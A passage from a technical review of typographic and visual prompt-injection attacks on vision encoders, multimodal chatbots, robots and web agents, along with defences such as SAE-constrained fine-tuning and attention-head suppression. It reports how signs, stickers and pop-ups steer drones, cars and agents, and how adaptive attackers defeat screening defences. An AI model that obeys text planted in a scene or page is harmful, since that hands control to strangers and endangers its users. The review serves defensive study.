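| BatchTopK SAE features | 97% | 56% |
| Transcoder features | 95% | 71% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |

The repair gains 23 points on the difficult group and loses 3 on the easy one, but both groups have land backgrounds. A classifier that predicted "waterbird" more often would show the same pattern, and the random removal shows that predictions can also shift toward "landbird". Results for landbirds on water would settle whether the repair did more than shift predictions, but Chen and colleagues report only these two groups.

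### Fine-tuning through a dictionary

Developers often retrain an encoder for their own task, which can add new spurious cues or destroy useful features. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, use an SAE to limit what the retraining may change. They train it on the original CLIP's image vectors, freeze it, and add two penalties while fine-tuning. With Δr as the change in an image's vector and Δs as the change in its code, the first penalty is

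‖Δr − W_dec Δs‖²

which is small when the dictionary can describe the change. The second penalises features that become active on an image where they were inactive before. The encoder may still strengthen or weaken the features it already used. One picture of a pirate ship, which the original CLIP had called a schooner, got the right label after fine-tuning made the "pirate ship" feature stronger than the "schooner" feature.

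They tested CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and on four sets of images that differ from it, including sketches and deliberately difficult photographs.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Average of the four other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Penalty on any change to the vector | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE penalties | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from keeping the vectors close to the originals, which a plain penalty achieves without an SAE. The SAE version had a clearer lead on photographs from wildlife cameras that differed from the training set (an F1 score of 38.1 against 34.7), though its score varied by 1.6 between runs.

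The experiment has limited use for removing spurious cues. The penalties discourage new features, but fine-tuning can still strengthen any spurious feature that CLIP already had. Morelli and colleagues did not test whether the influence of a known cue fell. A developer could add a penalty on the "graffiti" feature in the same way, but somebody would first have to find and check it.

Their measurements also show how much retraining can invalidate an audit of the public encoder. After ordinary fine-tuning, only 19% of the active features stayed the same, and the old dictionary approximated the new vectors less accurately than their average did. When fine-tuning included the SAE penalties, 78% stayed the same.

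### When the removed cue was useful

A street background is real evidence that an object is a fire hydrant. Suppose a blurred red shape looks equally like a hydrant and a post box, and hydrants are nine times as common as post boxes on that street. A model that uses the context can assign a 90% probability to a hydrant, while one that ignores it can assign only 50%. In a warehouse, relying on the street background leads the model to miss hydrants. Whether to remove the cue depends on where the system will work and which error does more harm.

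Compression traces can also be useful. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained on data where compression was strongly linked to class were better at detecting AI-generated images, probably because generators also leave low-level traces. Removing the traces may make an encoder worse at spotting fakes. Because the linear layer sits after the encoder, a developer can avoid this problem by using the layer for recognition and leaving it out for forgery detection.

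The choice is harder when one output serves both purposes. If most people in a robot's training images wear high-visibility vests, the robot may overlook someone without one. Removing the vest cue could help the robot notice that person, but it could also make the robot slower to notice a worker mostly hidden behind a shelf with only a strip of vest showing. Average accuracy would hide this trade-off, so the developer needs separate figures, before and after the repair, for people with vests, people without vests, vests on hangers and empty aisles. If the repair causes the robot to miss more workers in vests, adding training images of people without vests may be safer than deleting the cue.

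## Measuring how far written words mislead encoders, agents and robots

The 2021 pictures, such as the apple with the "iPod" note, don't show how often written words mislead a model. The encoder's failure rate alone isn't enough either, because the software that uses its output may correct a wrong label, discard it, or move a robot based on it.

### The encoder alone

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest set of real photographs for this test. Nine people photographed objects in homes, shops and streets, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten English word. A clock, for example, might have a note that reads "taxi". The set has 1,162 photographs, with 660 different objects and 206 words. The team also made two altered copies of each photograph, one with the writing covered in the colour of the note and one with the word put back in a computer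 font.

The copy with the blank note is a good baseline because the note hides the same part of the scene in both pictures, so any drop in accuracy between them must come from the word.

The team tested 99 encoders on zero-shot classification with two labels, the object and the written word. On average, handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 points and the computer font by 36. The table shows five of the encoders.

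| Encoder | Training data | Blank note | Handwriting | Computer font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | CommonPool, filtered with OpenAI's CLIP | 99.5% | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | CommonPool | 99.5% | 74.7% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | WebLI | 99.6% | 86.5% | 80.1% |

OpenAI's encoder scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it picked the written word more often than the object. The test is harsh because the written word is always one of the two labels. A warehouse classifier with no "taxi" label couldn't make this mistake. SCAM measures how strongly a written word competes with an object, which is useful for comparing encoders but doesn't predict the error rate of a finished product.

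The encoders in the first four rows share a network design, so the differences between them come from training. Filtering CommonPool, a large collection of web images and captions, with OpenAI's CLIP lowered accuracy on handwriting by 17 points. The same filter lowered the accuracy of a smaller encoder, ViT-B/16, by nearly the same amount (88.7% to 71.2%). This supports the earlier suspicion that filtering with CLIP passes CLIP's weakness on to encoders trained on the filtered data.

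SigLIP's lead is harder to explain because SigLIP differs from CLIP in both its training data and its loss. Westerhoff and colleagues compared SigLIP and CLIP models trained on the same captions, and SigLIP averaged 75.8% to CLIP's 69.0%, but they had only two models of each kind.

Some encoders resist written words because they can barely read. Seven ViT-B/32 models trained on only 128 million samples each lost less than one point of accuracy when handwriting was added, and most gained slightly. But they recognised only 88% to 91% of the objects when the notes were blank. The most robust ViT-B/16 models had also trained on far fewer samples than the others (about 1 billion, against 13 to 34 billion), so the differences the team found between training sets partly reflect how much each model trained. Encoders with smaller patches, which can resolve smaller print, tended to be less robust.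 An auditor who picks the encoder with the best SCAM score should check that it can still read text such as warning signs.

For encoders, digital words are only a rough substitute for handwriting, although Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that they are a reliable one. Among encoders with at least 90% accuracy on blank notes, words in a computer font misled the average encoder on 495 photographs and handwritten words on 359, so a test with digital text will usually overstate the danger of a handwritten note.

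### From the encoder to a chatbot

Westerhoff and colleagues also showed the photographs to multimodal chatbots and asked a multiple-choice question with the two labels as options. All the LLaVA models use the same OpenAI encoder, so the first four rows of this table show what different language models do with its output.

| Model | Blank note | Handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's encoder alone | 99.2% | 33.9% |
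| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The largest LLaVA model answered correctly on more than half the photographs that its encoder misclassified on its own. So the encoder's output, which for LLaVA includes the patch tokens, must still contain information about the object even when zero-shot classification misses it.

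Larger language models don't consistently correct the error better than smaller ones. LLaVA did no better with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion, and Google's Gemma 3 scored 58.1% with 4 billion, 52.0% with 12 billion and 81.7% with 27 billion. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the question made little difference.

Replacing the encoder didn't help either. The team trained a version of LLaVA with an encoder that loses 25 points to handwriting instead of 65. The new chatbot did no better on SCAM than the original and did worse on other tests. This was a preliminary experiment with one replacement, but it means developers can't assume a robust encoder will make a robust chatbot.

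### Misnaming an object and obeying an instruction

An auditor can learn very little from a low error rate on SCAM about whether a model will obey a sign. SCAM measures whether a model misnames objects, for example by calling the clock a taxi. A model that turns left because a placard reads "turn left" has read the scene correctly, and its mistake is to treat a stranger's text as an order. Better reading can help with the first problem and make the second worse.

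In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) sent 1,000 harmful requests from a safety benchmark to four models, first as typed text and then as a picture of the text with a neutral instruction to follow it. GPT-4o judged whether each model had complied. The three commercial models ran with the provider's guardrails off, so these rates are probably higher than a customer would see. The last column gives the rate at the font size at which each model complied most often.

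| Model | Complied with typed request | Complied with pictured request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (open weights) | 48.9% | 48.2% |

GPT-4o and Claude complied much less often when a harmful request came in one of these plain pictures than when it was typed, although people often describe images as a way around text-only safety training. Mistral and Qwen3-VL were about as vulnerable either way. The user sent the request in this experiment, which limits what the results show about agents. An agent that finds an instruction on somebody else's web page faces a different problem, because the instruction may be harmless in itself and wrong to follow only because the user didn't give it.

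The researchers also asked whether an embedding model could predict these rates without running the attack. For a typed request with vector y and its picture with vector x, they calculated

d = ‖ x/‖x‖ − y/‖y‖ ‖

which is small when the picture and the text point in similar directions. With JinaCLIP, a public CLIP-style model, the average distance fell from 1.265 at a font size of 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels. In terms of cosine similarity, that is a rise from 0.20 to 0.41. Across the twelve font sizes, distance and attack success had correlations between −0.71 and −0.80 for the four models. A second embedding model gave correlations between −0.81 and −0.93.

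Those correlations depend heavily on text that was too small to read. Attack success rose steeply as the text grew to about 10 pixels and then levelled off, while the distance between picture and text kept falling. Without the two smallest sizes, the published averages for JinaCLIP give correlations of about +0.2 for GPT-4o, +0.8 for Claude, −0.1 for Mistral and −0.6 for Qwen3-VL. Among readable pictures, the ones closest to their text were therefore no more effective against GPT-4o, Claude or Mistral.

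Other results in the study also seem to show that the distance measures legibility. Heavy blur raised the distance and lowered the success rate for every model. But moderate blur and a 30-degree rotation produced nearly the same distance (1.162 and 1.150), and Mistral complied with 73.5% of the blurred requests and only 37.7% of the rotated ones. One family of requests had the smallest average distance but never worked on GPT-4o as a picture, while another with a larger distance worked 38.4% of the time. A developer could use the distance to find out how far away a camera can read a sign, but not to distinguish dangerous signs from harmless ones.

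### A wrong label in a household robot

*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) traces how a wrong label affects a complete robot in simulation. The robot has to find an object, such as a cup, in a furnished home, pick it up and put it in a given place. It stores what it recognises in a three-dimensional map of 5-centimetre cubes, and uses the map to decide where to go and what to grasp.

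The robot's standard software, HomeRobot, recognises objects with a detector called Detic. Iranmanesh and Liu expected stickers to have no effect on Detic, so they added CLIP to the robot to avoid a null result. In their version, Detic still outlines each object, and CLIP compares the outlined part of the picture with the name of the goal. If the best match scores above 0.28, the robot treats it as the goal, whatever Detic called it. The experiment therefore tests a robot that Iranmanesh and Liu made vulnerable, as a stand-in for other systems that identify objects with CLIP, and isn't evidence that HomeRobot as released has this weakness.

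Their reason for expecting a null result is partly mistaken. They write that Detic doesn't use a joint embedding of images and language. But Zhou, Girdhar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Twenty-thousand Classes using Image-level Supervision*, the paper that introduced Detic, describe a detector that scores each region of an image as

s = Wf

where f is the region's vector and the rows of W are CLIP's text embeddings of the class names. Training pushes f towards the matching text embedding, so images and words do share a space. The image side is different from CLIP's, however. It starts from ImageNet weights and learns from labelled boxes and image labels, which give it much less reason to learn to read. Detic may well ignore stickers, but Iranmanesh and Liu report no trial of this, and it would have been a valuable control.

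The next difficulty was that the robot usually failed even without an attack. Of 1,199 episodes, it failed to find the object in 860, to pick it up in 159, to reach the destination in 121 and to put the object down in 49. It completed the whole task in 10. The researchers couldn't attribute a failure to a sticker if it would have happened anyway, so they tested the attack only on the 59 episodes in which the robot had reached the destination. They put a sticker with the goal's name on a surface where the robot would see it before it saw the real object.

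| Without the sticker, the robot | Episodes | Picked up the wrong thing with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 10 | 7 (70.0%) |
| Failed only at putting the object down | 49 | 33 (67.3%) |
| Total | 59 | 40 (67.8%) |

Iranmanesh and Liu call 67.8% an exact figure because they used every episode that qualified. It is exact for those episodes, but 59 episodes are a small sample for predicting what would happen in other homes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 78%.

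The paper describes a robot that delivers the wrong object, but only seven of the 40 cases ended in a delivery. In the other 33, the robot carried the wrong object to the destination and failed to put it down, as it had also failed to do before the attack. In 37 of the 40 cases, the wrong object was the sticker itself. In the other three, the robot picked up a knife that stood in front of the sticker, because the sticker was visible in the same part of the picture. These three cases are still worrying, since nobody had written "knife" anywhere.

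Once CLIP matches the sticker to the goal, the robot writes the goal's name into its map at that spot and never checks it again, so the error persists. In several episodes, the robot saw the sticker early, explored for a few seconds, then went back and grasped it because of the stored label. The wrong label controlled the rest of the task, not just one answer as it would in a chatbot.

In the 19 failed attacks, CLIP never scored the sticker above the threshold, usually because of the viewing angle or because something blocked the sticker. Raising the threshold wouldn't help separate stickers from real goals, because both scored between 0.28 and 0.30. Other objects scored at most 0.25.

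Iranmanesh and Liu propose three repairs, none of which they tested:

- The robot could require several views before it writes a label into the map.
- It could flag any view that contains printed text and check it by other means.
- It could run the classifier again just before grasping.

The last defence looks weak against the paper's own attack. The sticker was still in view during the grasp, so a second look with the same CLIP model would probably give the same answer. CLIP might also give the same answer from several views of a well-placed sticker. Flagging text addresses the cause more directly, but it would raise many false alarms in a kitchen full of labelled packages.

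### Signs that drones and vehicles obey

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested how signs affect vehicles whose decisions come from a multimodal chatbot. They used GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, an open model, in three tasks. A drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing, a car had to choose its next manoeuvre, and a second drone had to find a particular police car.

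The attacker used an automated search to choose the wording and colours of each sign. The attacker could query the model and knew its instructions, but had no access to its weights. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer on images not used in the search.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
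| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding the police car | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The columns without a sign matter most for InternVL, which chose the attacker's manoeuvre in a third of the driving images without an attack. The sign therefore accounts for only about 18 of the 51 points. The paper's introduction reports a top success rate of 95.5% for the police car task, but the highest value in the paper's results is 92.5%. Later papers repeat the 95.5% figure.

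Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better reading ability. The same model family had lost less than 3 points on SCAM's handwritten notes. The two tests use different images and questions, but together they support treating misnaming objects and obeying written instructions as separate failures. The police car task is closer to misnaming because the sign mislabels the car, whereas the driving signs contain instructions.

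In simulated flights, the drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but it flew to the other roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign. This is stronger evidence than the results in the table, because the drone saw the sign from changing heights and angles as it moved.

The team also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic car that had another vehicle in its path. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with a sign at the side. The corresponding figures for InternVL were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. In one case, GPT-4o listed the obstacle and noted the danger of a collision, but then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe to proceed. A sharper encoder wouldn't have prevented this, because GPT-4o had already identified the obstacle. The percentages are for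 commands given in response to photographs, though, and a real vehicle might have a separate brake that overrides them. The team also didn't test a blank sign, so the results don't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the board.

On the landing task, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours diverted GPT-4o in 25.5% of cases, while fully optimised signs diverted it in 72.8%. A tester who tried only a few plain signs would have greatly underestimated the risk.

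Text in a scene can also cause harm without changing the decision. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, found text that made models reason at length before answering. This text slowed the models by a factor of up to 6.96, or 4.74 when printed and placed in front of a camera.

### Agents that read screens

An agent that operates a computer from screenshots constantly sees text written by strangers. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested how well current defences protect such agents. They built copies of pages from ten websites and added pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices, such as one about an expired session. Each pop-up had a button that led to a page or file the attacker controlled. They counted the agent as compromised only if it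 went on to type into a fake login form, grant a permission or request a file.

The agent was Qwen3-VL-8B, in two versions. One received only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the buttons and fields on the page. Without any defence, the pop-ups compromised the screenshot-only version in 92.0% of runs and the other in 89.3%.

Some defences scan the page for suspicious content, some check whether each action fits the user's task, and some add warnings or examples to the agent's instructions. The researchers tested each defence against fixed pop-ups and then against an adaptive attacker, a language model that was given a description of the defence and had up to ten tries to revise each pop-up. This table shows the three defences that worked best against fixed pop-ups, and the average over all the defences. Each cell gives the rate of compromise with fixed pop-ups, then with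 adapted ones.

| Defence | Screenshots only | Screenshots and page elements |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard (scans the screenshot) | 24.3% → 78.3% | 15.9% → 80.6% |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 60.9% → 88.3% | 70.4% → 74.1% |
| In-context examples | 36.9% → 69.8% | 90.9% → 95.2% |
| Average of all defences | 78.2% → 91.9% | 81.4% → 92.0% |

SnapGuard's result shows why the attacker has to adapt. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, which the plain borders of the original test pages happened to trigger. SnapGuard wasn't detecting the attack, so changing the page's appearance was enough to get past it.

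The researchers also retrained one detector on their own fixed set of attack pages. The compromise rate on those pages fell to zero, but this doesn't show what an adaptive attacker could do. The retrained detector also raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups, depending on the test.

A better vision encoder would not solve this problem, because the pop-up is legible and looks normal, and the address behind the button isn't in the screenshot. The agent needs information about where a button leads and whether the user asked for it.

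An attack's measured success rate also depends on which stage of the attack a study counts. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, placed a specially trained image patch on web pages and measured its effect on five open agents at three stages. The patch contains no readable words, so it isn't a typographic attack, but the stages are the same. Across 600 cases, the model produced the attacker's command in 84.5%, the agent's software accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and the computer changed in the intended way in 20.3%. For one agent, UI-TARS, the rates were 100%, 25% and 0%, so a study that counted only the model's output would have ranked it the most dangerous of the five, although it was the safest.

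Companies that sell closed agents report much lower attack success rates than Zhang and colleagues found for open ones. The rates depend on where the agent works and how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat compared results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, or safety test report, for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. On a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time, so some of the test scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

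Later models did better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate for Mythos 5, a slightly earlier model than Opus 5, was 2.6%, which Anthropic had described as the best result so far on that test.

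These headline rates combine instructions in page text with any that reach the model through an image. An agent could block nearly all the instructions in page text and still obey a photographed sign, and the overall rate would barely change if the test contained few images. A buyer who plans to run an agent on screenshots would need the image figures separately. The developer also chose the test scenarios, and nobody has reported how Opus 5 does on the pop-ups that Zhang and colleagues designed, which don't show the harmful destination.

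### What a sound test reports

Suppose a developer is testing whether written notes mislead a warehouse robot, and has time for 500 picks in each condition. The developer first runs the picks with a blank note on the shelf, and the robot completes 400. The developer can't use the other 100 to test whether a word causes a failure, so the developer sets them aside and reports how many there were.

The robot won't repeat every success. When the developer reruns the 400 picks with the blank note, the robot fails 12. With a misleading word on the note, it fails 92, so the writing accounts for about 80 failures, or 20% of the 400. A further run with an irrelevant word such as "Tuesday" would show whether the word's meaning matters or any writing confuses the robot.

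The 20% rate applies to notes that the developer thought of. Someone else should then try to raise it, given a description of the robot's defences and a fixed number of attempts. The report should give the rate after the first attempt and after the last, as well as the rate of false alarms on text that isn't meant to mislead, because owners will switch off a defence that stops the robot at every shipping label.

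Finally, the developer needs to record what the robot did in each of the 92 failures. Abandoning the task, picking up the note and handing a worker the wrong chemical each count as one failure in the total. The log should show the label, the command, the physical result and any delay separately, so that an engineer can see whether a wrong label was corrected before the arm moved or was still in the robot's map when it did.

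## Locating and suppressing the attention heads that read text

In CLIP-style encoders, a small number of attention heads carry much of the information about written words into the class token. Researchers have found several ways to locate these heads, and a developer can try suppressing them when written words mislead an encoder. The encoder then recognises objects next to misleading notes much more accurately, but it becomes much worse at reading. Suppressing these heads has so far done little for multimodal chatbots.

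### Earlier defences that needed training

The first defences left the inner workings of the encoder unexplained and trained something to counteract the words. In 2022, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau added a learned linear layer to CLIP's output. PAINT, from the same year, retrains the image encoder on pictures with misleading words and then mixes the old and new weights:

θ = (1 − α)·θ_original + α·θ_retrained

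A small α keeps the encoder close to the original, which protects its other abilities.

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) trains a single vector without changing either of CLIP's encoders. The vector acts as an invented word in front of each class name, as in "a photo of a [new word] dog". One part of the training loss rewards the right answer on pictures with a wrong label written across them, and the other keeps the probabilities for ordinary pictures close to what they were without the new word.

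The table compares the three defences on CLIP's ViT-B/32. The first column gives the average over ten image collections, the second gives the average over the same collections with words digitally added to the images, and the last gives the average over three sets of photographs with misleading labels.

| Defence | Ordinary images | Digitally added words | Photographed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
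| Linear layer | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

PAINT and Defense-Prefix both used digital words for training, but PAINT improved much less on photographed ones. Retraining a whole encoder may give it more capacity to learn what the digital lettering looks like. Defense-Prefix changes only the text side, so it can't help a system that uses the image vectors without comparing them with class names.

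### Where an encoder starts to read

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first looked for the layers where written words reach the class token. They wrote a wrong label at a random position on each picture in a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Then they trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer of five OpenCLIP encoders, ranging in size from Base to the largest, bigG. One probe predicted the object and the other the written label.

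The probe for the object became gradually more accurate from layer to layer. The probe for the written label had low accuracy through the early layers, jumped in the second half of the network, and passed 99% at the last layer in all five encoders. Both probes usually improved after an attention step and got worse after an MLP, so Hufe and colleagues focused on the attention heads.

### Choosing the heads to remove

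A probe can show that the class token contains a word, but not which heads brought it there. To find candidates, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs and scored each head by where it directs the class token's attention:

score = attention on text patches / attention on all patches

In a grid with 14 rows, a head that spread its attention evenly would score 2/14, or 0.14. Most heads showed no preference for the text, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average. In the Base encoder, all of these heads were in the second half of the layers, and the probe's accuracy on the written label rose sharply only after the class token had passed them.

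A head that always looks at the bottom of a picture would also get a high score, whatever was there. The next stage guards against this by testing what each head does to accuracy, on pictures with text in random places:

1. Rank all the heads by score.
2. Take the next head on the list and set its contribution to the class token to zero. Its contributions to the patch tokens stay as they were.
3. If accuracy on the pictures with added words hasn't risen, put the head back and return to step 2. Stop after ten such heads in a row.
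4. If accuracy on clean pictures is now at least one percentage point below the original encoder's, put the head back and stop. Otherwise leave the head out and return to step 2.

The last rule ends the search at the first head whose suppression lowers accuracy too much, even if suppressing heads later in the list would lower it less. The search also needs labelled images. It took about an hour on one GPU for the Base encoder and six and a half hours for the Large one.

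The table shows the results for all five encoders. For the last column, Hufe and colleagues gave the encoders pictures of single words and had them choose the right word from a short list.

| Encoder | Heads removed | Pictures with added words | Clean pictures | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| Large | 29 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
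| H | 24 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| G | 29 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| bigG | 26 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

Hufe and colleagues report removing at most 10.1% of heads, which is 29 of 288 in the Large encoder. That total corresponds to 12 heads per layer, as in the Base size, but a Large vision transformer normally has 16, so the true share is probably nearer 7.6%.

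Suppressing the heads also improved accuracy on images that had not been used to find them. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 images with misleading labels, accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points. On the Large encoder, Dyslexify was more accurate than Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 (71.0% versus 62.2%) but much less accurate on Disentangling, a set of sticky-note photographs that Materzyńska and colleagues had made (60.6% versus 82.8%).

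They also tested a version of CLIP adapted to diagnose skin lesions. On one set of melanoma pictures, misleading labels lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads brought it back to 81.4%. On another set, with seven diagnoses, the labels lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5%, and removing the heads recovered only 5 of the 16 percentage points lost.

A much simpler defence than Dyslexify uses an ordinary text detector to find text and blurs it before the picture reaches the encoder. On pictures with added words, it was 2 to 11 points more accurate than Dyslexify in all five encoders, and it changed accuracy on pictures without added words by at most 0.3 points. The detector has to run on every image, whereas removing heads adds no computation once the search is over. Digital lettering is also easy to detect, and Hufe and colleagues didn't report this comparison on handwritten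 notes. Still, blurring is worth trying first for a developer who only wants accuracy and can accept the delay.

### Turning the heads up and down

For a more direct test of cause and effect, Hufe and colleagues kept the heads and changed how they divide their attention. In each head, the class token gives some weight to itself and the rest to the patches. The researchers set the weight on itself to α and rescaled the patch weights to fill the remainder:

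new weights = [ α, (1 − α) · A / ΣA ]

where A is the list of original patch weights. Suppose the class token gives itself 0.6 and gives two patches 0.10 and 0.30. With α = 0.4, the patch weights have to add up to 0.6 instead of 0.4, so both grow by half.

| | Class token | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| α = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

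At α = 1, the head moves no information from the patches to the class token, so it can't pass on the written word. Raising α made typographic attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. A figure caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the equation and the reported results agree. The image is the same at every setting, so the change in the model's answer must come from these heads.

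The heads already do something similar. The highest-scoring head in the Base encoder shifts attention from the class token to the patches when a picture contains text. Using only the weight on the patches, Hufe and colleagues could rank a picture with added words above one without them 88.7% of the time. Some of the supposedly clean pictures with high values had watermarks or copyright notices.

### What a head passes on

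Attention shows which parts of an image a head attends to, but a head can attend to a word and pass on very little about it. Liu, Ye and colleagues at the University of Virginia make this objection to Dyslexify. Their November 2026 paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, describes a way to examine what each head sends.

They train a transcoder on each attention layer in the last fifth of the network. Like the MLP transcoders described earlier, it predicts a component's output through a sparse code, but here every head has its own encoder:

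z = TopK([W₁x₁, W₂x₂, …, Wₕxₕ] + b_enc)
ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector xᵢ is the output of head i, and ŷ approximates what all the heads together add to the residual stream. Each feature reads from exactly one head, so the researchers can judge a head by its features, using two scores.

Clarity, a measure Qin and colleagues also used for Sparse CLIP, is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature. It is high for a mallard feature, which fires on pictures that look alike, but low for a text feature, which fires on product labels, book covers and watermarks in otherwise unrelated scenes. Heads whose features have low average clarity may therefore be the ones that read text.

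The clarity score depends on which model measures image similarity. When only a few different words appear across the images, CLIP rates images with the same word as similar, so text features look clear. With a five-word vocabulary, the correlation between the clarity ranking and the measured benefit of suppressing each head fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16. When Liu and colleagues measured similarity with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, the correlation was 0.59.

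**Text attribution** measures how much the written patches contribute to a feature. Suppose the head gives token j the attention weight aⱼ, and the token's content matches the feature's direction by gⱼ. The feature then receives b = Σ aⱼgⱼ. A small increase in the attention score of token j changes b at the rate

aⱼ(gⱼ − b)

which is positive only for tokens that support the feature more than average. The researchers set negative values to zero, average over the text patches and over the other patches, and divide the text average by the sum of the two averages. The result lies between 0 and 1.

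The invented numbers below show why this differs from attention. Both heads give half their attention to the text.

| Patch | Attention | Match, head A | Rate, head A | Match, head B | Rate, head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.5 | 4 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Object | 0.3 | 3 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Background | 0.2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.18 |

Dyslexify's attention score is 0.5 for both heads. The text attribution score is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.015) = 0.97 for head A and 0 for head B, because head B passes on no information about the text.

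Liu and colleagues select heads that stand out from the rest of their layer, for instance because their clarity is one standard deviation below the layer's average, and set α to 1 in those heads. The table gives averages over five OpenCLIP encoders. The last three columns show results on sets of images with misleading words, where PAINT refers to the 110 photographs that came with the defence of that name.

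| Defence | Clean pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

The attribution version leads Dyslexify by 4.7 points on RTA-100 and 12.1 on Disentangling. Its 0.7-point lead on PAINT is less than one photograph per encoder. The comparison is also inexact, because the Disentangling percentages for individual encoders make sense only if the new methods ran on 160 photographs and the older defences on 180. Hufe and colleagues had also reported higher averages for Dyslexify (68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2%), using more data to choose the heads. The last of these is slightly higher than the attribution version's average.

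A control with random heads gives better evidence that the selection works. For each encoder, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers, each the same size as the set chosen by clarity score. Suppressing a random set changed accuracy on pictures with added words by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the encoder, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 4 to 12 points. Suppressing the heads chosen by clarity worked better than suppressing the best of the 20 random sets in every encoder, though by only 0.2 points in the largest one.

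The selected heads respond to the shape of lettering rather than its meaning, since scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking as real words. In ViT-B/16, even a blank border predicted the heads' effects about as well as one with words. The scoring images have their text in a strip along one edge, so some of the "text" heads in that encoder may respond to borders in general.

### Suppressing a head only when it fires strongly

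The methods so far suppress the chosen heads on every image, including images without text. This considerably reduced performance for the largest encoder, ViT-bigG/14, where the clarity version lost 2.9 points on half of the clean test images and 3.3 on all of them.

Liu and colleagues reduced the loss with a gate. They measure the length φ of the vector that a head adds to the class token, and record its average μ and standard deviation σ on clean images. The gate suppresses the head on a new image only if

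(φ − μ)/σ > θ

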